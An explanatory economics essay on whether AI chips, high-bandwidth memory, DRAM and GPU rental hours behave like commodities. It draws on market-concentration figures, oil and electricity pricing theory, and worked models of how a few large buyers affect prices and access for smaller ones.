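# Are AI chips commodities? How GPU and memory prices form when a few buyers dominate demand

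## What a commodity is, and which chips and services are in question

A commodity is a good whose units are so alike that buyers do not care which seller's they get. Wheat, copper and crude oil are the usual examples. Many firms sell them, anyone can look up the price, and small buyers pay roughly the same price as large ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, the memory attached to them and rented machine time, and people who trade or finance these often compare them to oil. Salmon (2025) argued in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that computing power needs the kind of public market that brought investment into oil after crude futures arrived around 1983.

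Whether chips are a commodity like oil affects who can buy them. If they are, anyone with the money can buy at the going price, and a shortage raises the price for everyone. If they are not, access depends on a buyer's size, its willingness to pay in advance and its relationship with the seller, and a university or start-up may have to wait or go without even if it would gladly pay the price. The answer also matters to lenders and forecasters, who need a price that means the same thing to everyone.

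### Four goods

The word "compute" covers several goods that different firms sell to different customers, and the answer need not be the same for each.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers, which it does on thousands of small cores at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, such as the H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and the newer B200. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) also design their own accelerators.

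High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips packaged beside the accelerator. The accelerator's cores work so fast that ordinary memory would leave them idle, waiting for data. Conventional DRAM, such as DDR5, is the standardised working memory of servers, PCs and phones. HBM is also a form of DRAM, and the same three companies dominate both, so many market statistics combine them.

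A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The customer uses the chip remotely, in a cloud company's data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two ways of paying. Cloud companies publish hourly rates on their websites and charge separately for storage and network traffic. Larger customers negotiate private contracts, typically with a minimum annual spend.

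### One accelerator, from design to rental

Nvidia designs the B200, but the Taiwanese company TSMC, a foundry (a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs), prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Foundries do their most advanced printing with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each B200 needs two large pieces of finished silicon, called logic dies, of about 800 square millimetres each.

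The dies then go to packaging, where TSMC's CoWoS process mounts them and the HBM stacks side by side on a single base, so that data travels only a very short distance. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. The memory has to be available by the packaging stage, when a missing part delays everything else.

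Packaging failures are also expensive, because the dies and the memory are lost with the package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $2,900 for HBM, $1,100 for packaging, around $1,000 for packages that fail (plausibly $420 to $1,700) and only $900 for the logic dies. These are estimates of production cost, not of the price Nvidia charges.

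Packaged chips go to server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro, which build them into servers and racks. A cloud company installs the racks, supplies power and cooling, and rents out the machines or uses them itself. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out GPUs. The final customer might be a start-up training a model. In Salmon's description, the customer's chief operating officer calls Amazon or CoreWeave and asks for a price.

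If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ times 1%. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this standard result to conclude that bottlenecks far up the supply chain threaten AI through lost supply rather than through price. That is true of gallium, a metal that accounts for almost none of a chip's cost, but not of HBM. Epoch AI put memory at 63% of all spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. At that share, a 10% rise in the price of HBM adds about 6% to the component bill, so a memory shortage can hurt AI through both price and lost supply.

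### How many sellers there are

The usual measure of how far a few firms dominate a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

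In DRAM, for example, Samsung had 39.4% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 24.9%, Micron 23.3% and the Chinese maker CXMT 9.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The squares of these shares are 1,552, 620, 543 and 90, which add up to an index of about 2,800, the equivalent of three and a half equal firms. The shares include HBM, so the index for conventional DRAM alone may differ somewhat. SK Hynix regained ground in the third quarter, when the three leaders had 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), but the index barely changed.

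The same calculation works for most of the other steps. The HBM shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the foundry shares come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Where only the leader's share is available, the index is at least the square of that share.

| Step | Leading sellers | HHI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
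| Accelerator design | Nvidia, about 86% | at least 7,400 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Lithography machines for advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chip fabrication, all foundry work | TSMC, 72.5% | at least 5,250 | Q2 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| Chip fabrication, advanced processes only | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
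| All DRAM | Samsung 39.4%, SK Hynix 24.9%, Micron 23.3%, CXMT 9.5% | about 2,800 | Q2 2026 | Evertiq |
| CoWoS-type packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services of all kinds | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Server assembly is missing because many firms do it and their trade is hard to trace. HBM is somewhat less concentrated than a year earlier, when SK Hynix held 64% and the index stood near 4,800. With only three makers, the index cannot fall below 3,333.

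The cloud figure is the least reliable, so the concentration of GPU-hour sellers is less certain than that of sellers of the other goods. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy because it uses shares of cloud revenue instead of installed computing capacity, and that revenue includes website and database hosting as well as AI. Ownership of the chips appears more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But not all of that computing power is for sale, since Meta, for example, mostly runs its own applications.

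Buyers are few as well, at least in the middle of the chain. By Epoch AI's estimate, four accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of all HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, measured by value for the memory. They took only about 12% of advanced logic dies, which also go into phones and PCs. A maker of HBM and its customers thus face each other in very small numbers, and a count of sellers alone cannot predict who gets the better of the bargain. (Nvidia has a few very large customers of its own, too.)

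The index also doesn't track prices. On Counterpoint's figures, DRAM became less concentrated between mid-2025 and mid-2026, with the HHI falling from about 3,100 to 2,750 as CXMT grew. DRAM revenue nearly quintupled over the same year. In the third quarter, that growth still came far more from higher prices than from higher volumes, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. In that report, Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi says that AI has turned memory from a commodity into a scarce resource, and that buyers now care more about securing supply than about negotiating the price. If Choi is right, whether a good is a commodity depends partly on market conditions, so it can stop behaving like one even if the good itself hasn't changed.

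### Six tests

No single property makes something a commodity. Six matter here, some more than others, and most commodities lack at least one of them.

A commodity's units should be fungible, meaning that a buyer can take any seller's unit and change nothing else. This depends on the buyer's whole set-up as much as on the product. A chip that does the same calculations as its rival is not a substitute if the buyer has to rewrite software to run on it.

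When units differ, buyers and sellers need an agreed grade, a written description of which differences count. Analysts have a rough one for accelerators, the "H100-equivalent". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, so a seventh-generation Google TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because performance in use can differ from the specification. It works well enough for counting the world's chips, but it is much more doubtful that anyone would sign a purchase contract in such units.

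Rented hours raise the same difficulty even when the chip is identical. *Compute as a Commodity*, by the investment firm Variant, points out that the price of an hour on an H100 varies with the region, the server and network around the chip, and the length of the contract.

A commodity market should have many sellers and many buyers, so that none of them can move the price alone. Oil meets this standard only loosely, since the OPEC countries supply between 32% and 40% of the world's crude, so it would be unfair to apply it strictly to chips. But a market in which one firm has 86% is far more concentrated than oil.

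A public price is one that outsiders can observe and that much of the trade pays. A list price does not qualify if the big customers all pay something else. In DRAM, the price outsiders see can differ from what many buyers pay. Going into the fourth quarter of 2026, price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the volumes bought, according to Evertiq, while buyers without such agreements had no ceiling.

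Sellers can hold storable goods until the market improves, which ties today's price to future prices through a link that economic theory describes with exact formulas. A GPU-hour that goes unrented can't be sold later. A chip can be stored, but, as Semafor notes, it loses value whenever a new generation comes out. Storability is the least decisive of the six, because exchanges trade electricity even though nobody can store it cheaply in bulk, although its price is more volatile as a result.

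Finally, a commodity should have the same price everywhere, apart from transport costs. If copper sells for more in Rotterdam than in Shanghai, and the gap is larger than the shipping cost, traders ship copper to Rotterdam until the gap shrinks to that cost. If a larger gap lasts, something is stopping them, such as a law, a contract or a lack of ships.

Fungibility, a public price and a single price across places matter most for who gets access and on what terms, because they determine whether a small buyer who gets a poor offer can turn to someone else.

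### How crude oil gets its price

Since oil is the standard of comparison, it helps to know that oil does not have one price either. Crude from different fields varies in density and sulphur, and refineries pay more for the kinds that suit them. The trade copes by picking a few benchmark grades and pricing the rest against them:

price of a cargo = benchmark price + differential

The differential, which may be negative, reflects quality and location. On 24 December 2025, *Argus Crude* (2025), a daily price sheet from Argus Media, listed buyers' bids at $63.53 a barrel for North Sea Dated, the benchmark for physical cargoes of Brent-type crude. Johan Sverdrup, a Norwegian crude, was 90 cents below the benchmark, at $62.63. American crude delivered to Rotterdam was $1.85 above it, at $65.38. A buyer and a seller who agree on "Dated minus 90 cents" for a cargo two months away fix only the differential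 and leave the dollar price to the market.

The oil benchmark comes from several connected markets. Specialist firms such as Argus and its rival Platts collect bids, offers and completed deals, and publish an assessment every day. Swaps and futures trade alongside the physical cargoes, and futures are standard exchange-traded contracts that pay according to the price at a set future date (Somasekhar and Lawler, 2023, *U.S. crude to dominate Brent oil benchmark under index change*). *An Anatomy of the Crude Oil Pricing System*, a study from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, found it simplistic to treat the benchmark price as forming separately from these financial markets. Outsiders can still see the result, and Platts's version, Dated Brent, sets the price for more than 60% of the oil traded globally, according to Marine Link's *Platts* (2025).

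An agreed grade is a convention that somebody has to maintain. Brent, for example, originally meant oil from the North Sea, and as production there declined, the benchmark was based on fewer and fewer barrels. In 2023 Platts added WTI Midland, a crude from Texas, to keep enough cargoes in the benchmark.

Oil prices also differ more between places when shipping is disrupted. The gap between Brent and West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the American benchmark, mostly stayed between $2 and $5 a barrel from 2023 to 2025, according to RBN Energy. During the Iran war it widened to $12.63 on 19 March 2026, the largest gap since January 2014 according to S&P Global's *WTI discount to Brent widest since 2014* (2026), and RBN Energy later put it at $13.96. In 2014 the United States still banned most exports of its crude, so law as well as war can cause prices to diverge within a commodity market. A fair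 test for chips is therefore whether price gaps are temporary or built in.

### Oil before it had a market

For much of the twentieth century, oil would have failed most of these tests. A handful of large companies, the "Seven Sisters", controlled most internationally traded crude and announced its price. Producing countries taxed the companies based on these posted prices, so a lower posted price meant less government revenue. Variant recounts that when the Soviet Union undercut the posted price during a glut in the 1950s, the companies cut their posted prices for Middle Eastern oil without telling the producing countries. Those countries responded by founding OPEC in 1960, and in the 1970s they took over the oilfields and began setting prices themselves.

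In the mid-1980s, producers replaced OPEC's official prices with formulas tied to a benchmark, because volatile spot markets had made fixed prices hard to defend. The supporting markets were still young. According to *Oil Pricing Systems*, also from the Oxford institute, New York's crude futures contract was in its fourth year, and London's successful Brent contract was still a year away. Formula pricing has kept the same basic form since.

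Chips that fail the tests in 2026 may still pass them later, as oil went from posted prices to a world benchmark within about fifteen years. Crude oil itself was much the same in 1990 as in 1970, but its ownership had changed. The big companies had moved crude from their own wells to their own refineries, and once they lost the wells they had to buy on the open market like everyone else. Variant, which invests in new markets and would like to see this one succeed, makes the similar point that oil futures gained strength only after the Seven Sisters had weakened. But Google and Amazon today are closer to the oil companies of the 1960s, because they design accelerators mainly for their own data centres.

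Applied to the four goods, the six tests raise these questions:

| Test | Accelerator | High-bandwidth memory | Conventional DRAM | GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungible units | Can a buyer replace an Nvidia GPU with a Google or AMD chip without rewriting software? | Can a chip designer swap one maker's stacks for another's? | Does one maker's DDR5 module work in place of another's? | Does an hour on one cloud's H100 do the same work as an hour on another's? |
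| Agreed grade | Would anyone trade in H100-equivalents? | Does the generation (HBM3E, HBM4) settle what arrives, or does each customer set its own terms? | Do industry standards tell a buyer everything that matters? | Which region, network and contract length count as standard? |
| Many sellers and buyers | Do rival chips limit what Nvidia can charge? | Who has the upper hand when three makers face four large buyers? | Do the few makers compete on price or hold back output? | Do neoclouds add enough independent sellers? |
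| Public price | Does anyone outside the deal know what a large buyer pays? | Does any contract price become public? | Do published prices match what the largest buyers pay? | Do published averages reflect private contracts? |
| Storability | How fast does an unused chip lose value? | Can a maker stockpile stacks meant for one generation of accelerator? | How far do stocks soften a shortage? | What happens to prices when nobody can save an idle hour? |
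| One price across places | Does the same chip cost the same in the United States and in China? | Do export rules divide the market? | Do buyers in different countries pay the same for the same module? | Do hourly rates differ between regions by more than power and network costs explain? |

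## What economic theory predicts when a few firms sell to a few buyers

Unlike crude oil, GPU-hours can't be stored. Oil also has thousands of buyers, while four companies buy over 90% of all high-bandwidth memory. Models of electricity prices cover goods that can't be stored, and models of bargaining and buyer power cover markets with a few large customers. The most important question for small buyers is whether a giant customer raises or lowers chip prices for everyone else, and economic theory supports both answers.

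### Storage and the forward price of oil

A forward price is a price that two parties agree today for delivery on a later date. When a good keeps, anyone can work out roughly what that price should be. Suppose a trader borrows the price of a barrel, buys the barrel, puts it in a tank and, on the same day, signs a contract to deliver it later. By the delivery date the barrel has cost the trader its original price plus interest and storage, which comes to

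S · e^((r + c)T)

Here S is the spot price, T is the time until delivery in years, r is the yearly interest rate, and c is the yearly storage cost as a share of the oil's price. The formula uses e (about 2.718) because these rates compound continuously.

If the forward price, F, is higher than this total, the trader earns a profit without risk. Other traders copy the deal. Their buying pushes S up and their forward sales push F down until the profit is gone, so F can't stay above the total for long.

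A refinery with oil in stock can do the opposite, selling a barrel now and buying it back forward. That saves interest and storage but leaves the refinery short if a tanker arrives late. Economists call the value of having stock at hand the convenience yield, y, and express it as a yearly rate too. Refineries sell from stock until the saving no longer makes up for the lost convenience, which gives the full relation:

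F = S · e^((r + c − y)T)

With oil at $60, interest at 4%, storage at 6% and no convenience yield, the six-month forward price is 60 · e^0.05, or $63.08. If oil becomes scarce and the convenience yield rises to 15%, the forward price drops to $58.52. Nobody can observe the convenience yield directly, and analysts usually calculate it from the forward and spot prices. The relation can therefore fit almost any forward price below the ceiling, so its real prediction is that the forward price won't exceed the ceiling.

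Storage also spreads the effect of a shortage on prices over time. Traders who expect a shortage next summer buy oil now and store it, so the price rises immediately but rises less next summer than it otherwise would.

### Why the relation fails for a GPU-hour

A trader can't buy an H100-hour now and store it for later delivery, as the oil trader can with oil, so today's price puts no ceiling on the forward price. If an hour costs $2 today and everyone expects it to cost $5 next June, the June forward price can be near $5 while today's price stays at $2. For oil, with the interest and storage costs above, the one-year forward price could be at most 10.5% higher than the spot price.

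Some customers can postpone their work, which partly substitutes for storage. According to *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), companies that sell inference (the use of trained models) offer batch services that return results within a day at half the standard price. This helps move work from a busy afternoon to a quiet night but does little about a shortage that lasts a year, so prices have to adjust to the shortage that remains. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a commodity market in inference, also argues that without inventories, price changes have to absorb imbalances between supply and demand.

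A reservation for future hours is different, because the holder can sometimes resell it. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) adapts the oil relation to such reservations:

G = P · e^((r + u − q − η)T)

G is the forward value of an hour if the supplier stays in business, and P is today's hourly price. u is the cost of reselling the reservation, q is the convenience of having reserved capacity, and η is the rate at which newer hardware reduces the value of older hardware. The paper sets η at 25% a year for the first two and a half years of decline after a successor's launch, and at 20% for the next two years. With interest at 4% and u and q at zero, an hour that costs $2.40 today is worth about $1.95 for delivery in a year. Obsolescence alone would reduce an hour's value by about 46% in two and a half years and 64% in four and a half.

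This formula resembles the one for oil, but no trade keeps prices in line with it. Many customers cannot resell their reservations, in which case u is infinite. Even when they can, the supplier may go bankrupt or a new chip may arrive early, and no traded instrument covers those losses. The paper concludes that no unique arbitrage price exists. It also attributes much of the fall in H100 rents to oversupply, so an obsolescence rate taken from Nvidia's product plans isn't enough to predict rents.

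### Electricity as the closer model

Electricity has the same problem, and the standard account of its forward prices is Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon's *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets* (2002). In their model, generators sell power to retailers, who resell it to households at a fixed tariff. Demand is uncertain, and each further unit of power costs more to generate than the one before. Both sides dislike risk and trade forward contracts with each other to reduce it. The forward price then comes out approximately as

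F = E(P) + α · Var(P) + γ · Skew(P)

where E(P) is the spot price that traders expect, Var(P) measures how much it varies, and Skew(P) measures how far it leans towards rare, very high spikes. The coefficient α is negative and γ is positive.

Generators earn more when prices are high, so they like to sell forward to lock in some of that income. In ordinary conditions, retailers also do well when demand is high, because they sell more power at a profit, so they have little reason to buy forward. That pushes F below the expected price. During a price spike, however, retailers lose money on the extra power they sell, because it costs more than the tariff they collect. The more likely a spike is, the more they will pay to buy forward. In Bessembinder and Lemmon's early evidence from American power markets, the premium was largest in summer, when air conditioning makes spikes likely.

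In a market for compute, a neocloud would be in the generator's position, and a start-up selling a chatbot at a fixed monthly fee would be in the retailer's. Suppose an hour of compute costs $2 in nine months out of ten and $12 in the tenth. The average is $3, but the start-up might pay $3.50 in advance if a month at $12 would ruin it. A forward price above today's price would then include both a forecast and an insurance premium, and we would have to estimate the premium to work out the forecast.

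*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) prices each AI request the way power grids price electricity. The price covers network costs, energy at the local rate, power capacity when the site has reached its limit, and GPU time when GPUs are scarce. When GPUs are idle, the GPU charge is zero and the price falls to little more than the cost of running the machine. When they are all busy, the price rises to whatever the marginal user will pay. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also borrows from electricity pricing. It models the price of AI output as making sudden jumps but tending to return to a long-run level, which itself falls over time.

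The comparison with electricity has limits. A power grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, while some computing can wait until night. New GPUs can also make older ones obsolete every year or two, unlike new power stations. In Bessembinder and Lemmon's model, generators and retailers are separate firms, whereas a hyperscaler owns GPUs, rents them out and uses them itself.

### What a price for compute contains

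*(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (Federico Bandi, 2026) applies asset pricing, the branch of finance that explains what assets are worth, directly to the compute market. Bandi places this market between the firms that build data centres and the firms that make models, so the price of compute reflects both. More expensive chips or electricity raise the price from the supply side, while wider use of AI raises it from the demand side by making training and inference worth more. Futures on compute would let financial markets combine scattered opinions about the future of the AI economy.

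Bandi also estimates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide computing services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The estimate covers all installed chips, so it includes hours that owners use themselves rather than rent out.

How much outsiders could learn from the price depends on which deals they can see. The preliminary view of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) is that prices form mainly in opaque deals between two parties, and that undisclosed agreements account for most of the economic value. The price of an hour of compute can rise because chips cost more or because AI is earning more, so even with a perfect price, outsiders would also need quantities to tell which.

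### Storing a chip and the durable-goods problem

Storing a chip, unlike storing oil, means giving up rental income while the chip becomes outdated. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000. Rented around the clock at $2.40 an hour, it would bring in about $21,000 a year before costs. Rice (2026) argues in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* that specialised AI hardware becomes obsolete much faster than other capital, so an economy must spend heavily on replacements just to maintain its computing power.

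Durability can also hurt a seller with no rivals. Ronald Coase described the problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), using the example of a single owner of all the land in the United States. In a version with chips, one of two customers would pay $60,000 for a chip, the other would pay $30,000, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. The monopolist would like to charge $60,000, sell one chip and earn $50,000. But once it has made that sale, it can earn another $20,000 by cutting the price to $30,000 for the second customer. The first customer can foresee the cut, so it waits. Unless the seller can commit to keeping the price up, it may never get its $60,000. Coase argued that if the seller can change its price quickly enough, the price falls to the competitive level at once.

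A seller can escape Coase's problem by renting the good out, promising to make only a few, or making it less durable. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies the problem to the whole AI supply chain, including chips. For accelerators, frequent new generations shorten each chip's useful life, so last year's chips compete less with this year's. A shortage of packaging or memory solves the problem even better. If a chip designer can't get parts for another million chips, customers have no reason to expect it to flood the market.

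How much a customer gains by waiting depends on that shortage. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) includes two price scenarios for Nvidia's Rubin generation. If memory supply recovers in 2028, the price falls from $72,000 in 2027 to $58,000, so waiting saves 19%. If the shortage continues, the price rises from $76,000 to $78,000. In both cases, a customer who waits also loses a year of use. Coase's argument would therefore predict modest margins for a chip monopolist when customers are patient and parts are plentiful. It applies much less to a market where neither is true, so high margins at Nvidia would not refute it.

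### Restraint or a race

A very large customer has to consider its own effect on the price, which a small customer can ignore. *GATE* assumes that someone buying a few chips pays roughly the same for each, but that at the scale of the world economy the cost of additional computing power rises sharply because the semiconductor supply chain takes time to adjust. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and they apply the same theory to any buyer large enough to move the price.

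Suppose chipmakers can produce 100 units and no more. Small buyers together want 100 − P units at a price of P, and one large buyer orders 50. The price settles where total orders equal capacity:

50 + (100 − P) = 100, so P = 50

The small buyers get the other 50 units. If the large buyer orders 60, the price rises to 60 and the small buyers get 40, because each extra unit the large buyer gets leaves one fewer for them.

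Now suppose that a higher price brings out more supply, so that chipmakers produce 50 + P units. An order for 50 still gives a price of 50, but an order for 60 gives

60 + (100 − P) = 50 + P, so P = 55

The small buyers now get 45. Of the large buyer's ten extra units, five are new output and five come from the small buyers.

For any order of L units, the price with this rising supply is (50 + L)/2. The large buyer's total bill is therefore

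L × (50 + L)/2 = 25L + L²/2

When the buyer takes L units, one more unit adds 25 + L to its bill. At L = 50 that is 75, although the market price is only 50. The other 25 comes from the extra order raising the price by 0.5 on each of the 50 units the buyer was already taking. If capacity is fixed, the extra order raises the price by 1 instead, and one more unit adds 100 to the bill.

Suppose each unit is worth 75 to the large buyer. If it ignored its effect on the price, it would order 100 units, which would raise the price to 75 and leave small buyers with 25 units. If it takes that effect into account, it orders only 50 units and pays 50 each. Small buyers also pay the lower price, and they get 50 units instead of 25. Chipmakers sell less and earn less, and some output that the large buyer values above its cost is not made.

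Large buyers' incentive to limit orders to keep the price down weakens quickly as their number grows, because each bears only part of the price rise its order causes. The table extends the example, assuming that the price rises with the total quantity ordered, all buyers pay the same price, and the large buyers are equal in size and choose their orders independently.

| Large buyers | Value of a unit to each | Their total order | Price | Left for small buyers |
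|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 67 | 58 | 42 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 35 |
| Very many | 75 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 85 | 15 |

Four large buyers acting separately lose most of the price reduction that a single buyer could get by purchasing less. They could regain it by agreeing to cut purchases together, but competition law generally forbids buyers' cartels.

The last row represents a race. If each company fears losing customers if it falls behind, a chip is worth more to it than the chip's direct earnings. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, say that AI infrastructure firms prioritize deployment speed over other considerations for this reason. When the researchers counted the computing lost while waiting for power, a faster but usually more expensive solar and battery system became the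 cheapest option they studied in 85% of US locations. Firms that will pay extra for electricity to start sooner will probably pay extra for chips too.

Rising capital spending doesn't establish that buyers are racing each other for chips, because even a single buyer that limits its orders to hold down the price will order more when chips become more valuable to it. In the example, raising the value of a unit from 75 to 100 raises that buyer's order from 50 to 75 and the price from 50 to 62.5. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and reports projections above $800 billion for 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow. These figures are consistent with a race, but to distinguish one from restrained buying, we would need to know how much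 more the companies would have bought had they ignored their effect on the price.

### When the two sides bargain

The example so far has one price for everyone. When three memory makers face four chip designers, each pair negotiates, and the result depends on what each side could do without the other. A simple way to write this is

p = s + β(b − s)

where s is the lowest price the seller would accept, b is the highest price the buyer would pay, and β is the share of the difference that goes to the seller. If the seller could get 50 elsewhere, the buyer could manage with an alternative costing 70, and they split the difference equally, the price is 60. If the buyer designs a chip of its own that lowers b to 60, it pays 55. If a shortage means that someone else would pay the seller 65, the original buyer has to pay 67.5.

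Size matters because it changes these alternatives. In the example with rising supply, if the large buyer walked away, the price would fall from 50 to 25 and the chipmakers' revenue from 5,000 to 1,875, so they would give up a lot to keep that buyer. But if a rival is waiting to take the same 50 units at 50, threatening to leave gives the buyer no leverage. The same company can therefore get a large discount in a glut and none in a shortage.

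A buyer's alternatives also depend on how much engineering it takes to switch chips. Salmon's Bloomberg article suggests that a customer who wants B200s might accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money, but *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* argues that customers switch between chips by redesigning their work, not in response to a lower price. A firm that can spread the cost of that redesign over a hundred thousand chips has a credible alternative, while a university with fifty probably doesn't.

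Large buyers can also offer to pay early. A seller may accept a lower price, or give a customer priority, in return for prepayment or a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the goods. Paying $100 one year early costs $4 for a company that borrows at 4% and $12 for a start-up that borrows at 12%. According to the investment platform Augment, OpenAI has committed $38 billion over seven years to Amazon's cloud and more than $300 billion over five years to Oracle. Augment argues that such contracts leave OpenAI less exposed to hourly rental prices.

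The effect of prepayment on other buyers depends on whether it adds capacity. If the large buyer orders 60 units and its prepayment pays for ten more units of supply, so that chipmakers produce 60 + P units at price P, the price stays at 50 and small buyers still get 50 units. If the prepayment only reserves existing supply, small buyers lose five units, as before.

Fixed-price contracts also weaken a large buyer's incentive to limit its purchases. A buyer that has already secured 50 units at 50 each can order ten more at 55 each for 550. Without the contract, those ten units would have added 800 to its bill, because it would have paid the higher price on all 60. Large buyers in a market with many long-term fixed-price contracts may therefore have little reason to hold back, even when their purchases strongly affect the price.

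### Discounts, the waterbed and shutting out rivals

A discount for a large customer doesn't automatically raise prices for smaller ones, though people often assume it does. Economists call such a rise the waterbed effect, because pushing one side of a waterbed down makes the other side rise. Suppose the large buyer in the rising-supply example takes its usual 50 units but negotiates a price of 40. Chipmakers still produce 100 units as long as the price on further sales is 50, and small buyers still want 50 units at that price. Small buyers therefore still pay 50, and the discount simply transfers 500 from the chipmakers to the large buyer. If the chipmakers could have earned more by charging small buyers more, they would already have done so.

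The waterbed effect requires some further link between the large buyer's discount and the rest of the market. The discount might lead the large buyer to order 60 units, which raises everyone else's price to 55. Or lower profits might lead chipmakers to build less capacity. If they then produce only 40 + P, the price for small buyers is again 55. Roman Inderst and Tommaso Valletti model a third link in *Buyer Power and the "Waterbed Effect"* (2011). The discount lets a large retailer lower its own prices and take customers from smaller retailers. The smaller retailers then buy less and gain less from finding another supplier, so their existing supplier can charge them more. Similarly, a large AI laboratory might use discounted chips to undercut a start-up, which would then shrink and get worse terms on its next order.

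A large buyer might also order more than it needs to keep supply from its rivals, which economists call a form of foreclosure. In the example, ordering 60 units instead of the 50 it needs costs the large buyer an extra 800. It also takes five units from small buyers and raises the price of the 45 they still get by 5 each. The strategy pays only if the large buyer earns the 800 back from customers its rivals can no longer serve. American courts are wary of such claims. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the bidding led the larger company to sell its products below cost, and that the company was likely to recover its losses later.

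Foreclosure can also involve low prices. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* argues that companies with existing fleets of chips should set prices above their running costs but low enough to discourage newcomers, who would still have to buy the hardware. Low GPU-hour prices would help start-ups that rent but hurt a neocloud trying to enter the market, so a low rental price doesn't by itself mean competition is strong.

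### Why a cloud company watches the rental price

A hyperscaler can use a GPU-hour to train its own model or rent the hour to someone else. Even though the company owns the chip, using it internally means giving up the rent, so the rental price is the threshold for internal use. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, the company should keep it for internal projects that earn more than that and rent it out otherwise. If the rent rises to $4, the company should rent out the chip rather than use it for a project that earns $3 an hour.

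So the supply of rented hours can grow even when nobody builds new capacity. Suppose cloud companies own 150 units of capacity. They have no internal use for 50, and the values of their internal uses for the other 100 are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of P, they rent out the 50 idle units and the P units whose internal value is below the price, for a total of 50 + P. This is the same rising supply as in the example. The supply of GPU-hours may therefore respond to price within weeks, while a new memory factory takes years to build.

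The comparison leaves out two things. A cloud company may refuse to rent to a competitor at $4 if the competitor would use the hour to win the cloud company's customers, in which case the rent understates what the company gives up. A company that rents out many GPUs also gains from a high hourly price but prefers a low chip price.

### Evidence that would separate the predictions

A rising price doesn't settle whether large buyers hold back or race, since a boom in AI would raise prices either way. A discount for large buyers doesn't settle it either, because a company can pay less than others while its orders raise the price for everyone. More useful evidence would be:

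| What to look at | If large buyers hold back | If large buyers race for scarce supply |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' factories | Some capacity stays idle or unbuilt | Factories run full |
| Large buyers' orders | They stop while another unit is still worth much more than its price | They order until another unit is worth little more than its price |
| Contract terms | Sellers offer discounts and let customers cancel | Customers prepay, accept minimum prices and commit for years |
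| Small buyers | They get more units at a lower price | They get fewer units at a higher price, or wait |

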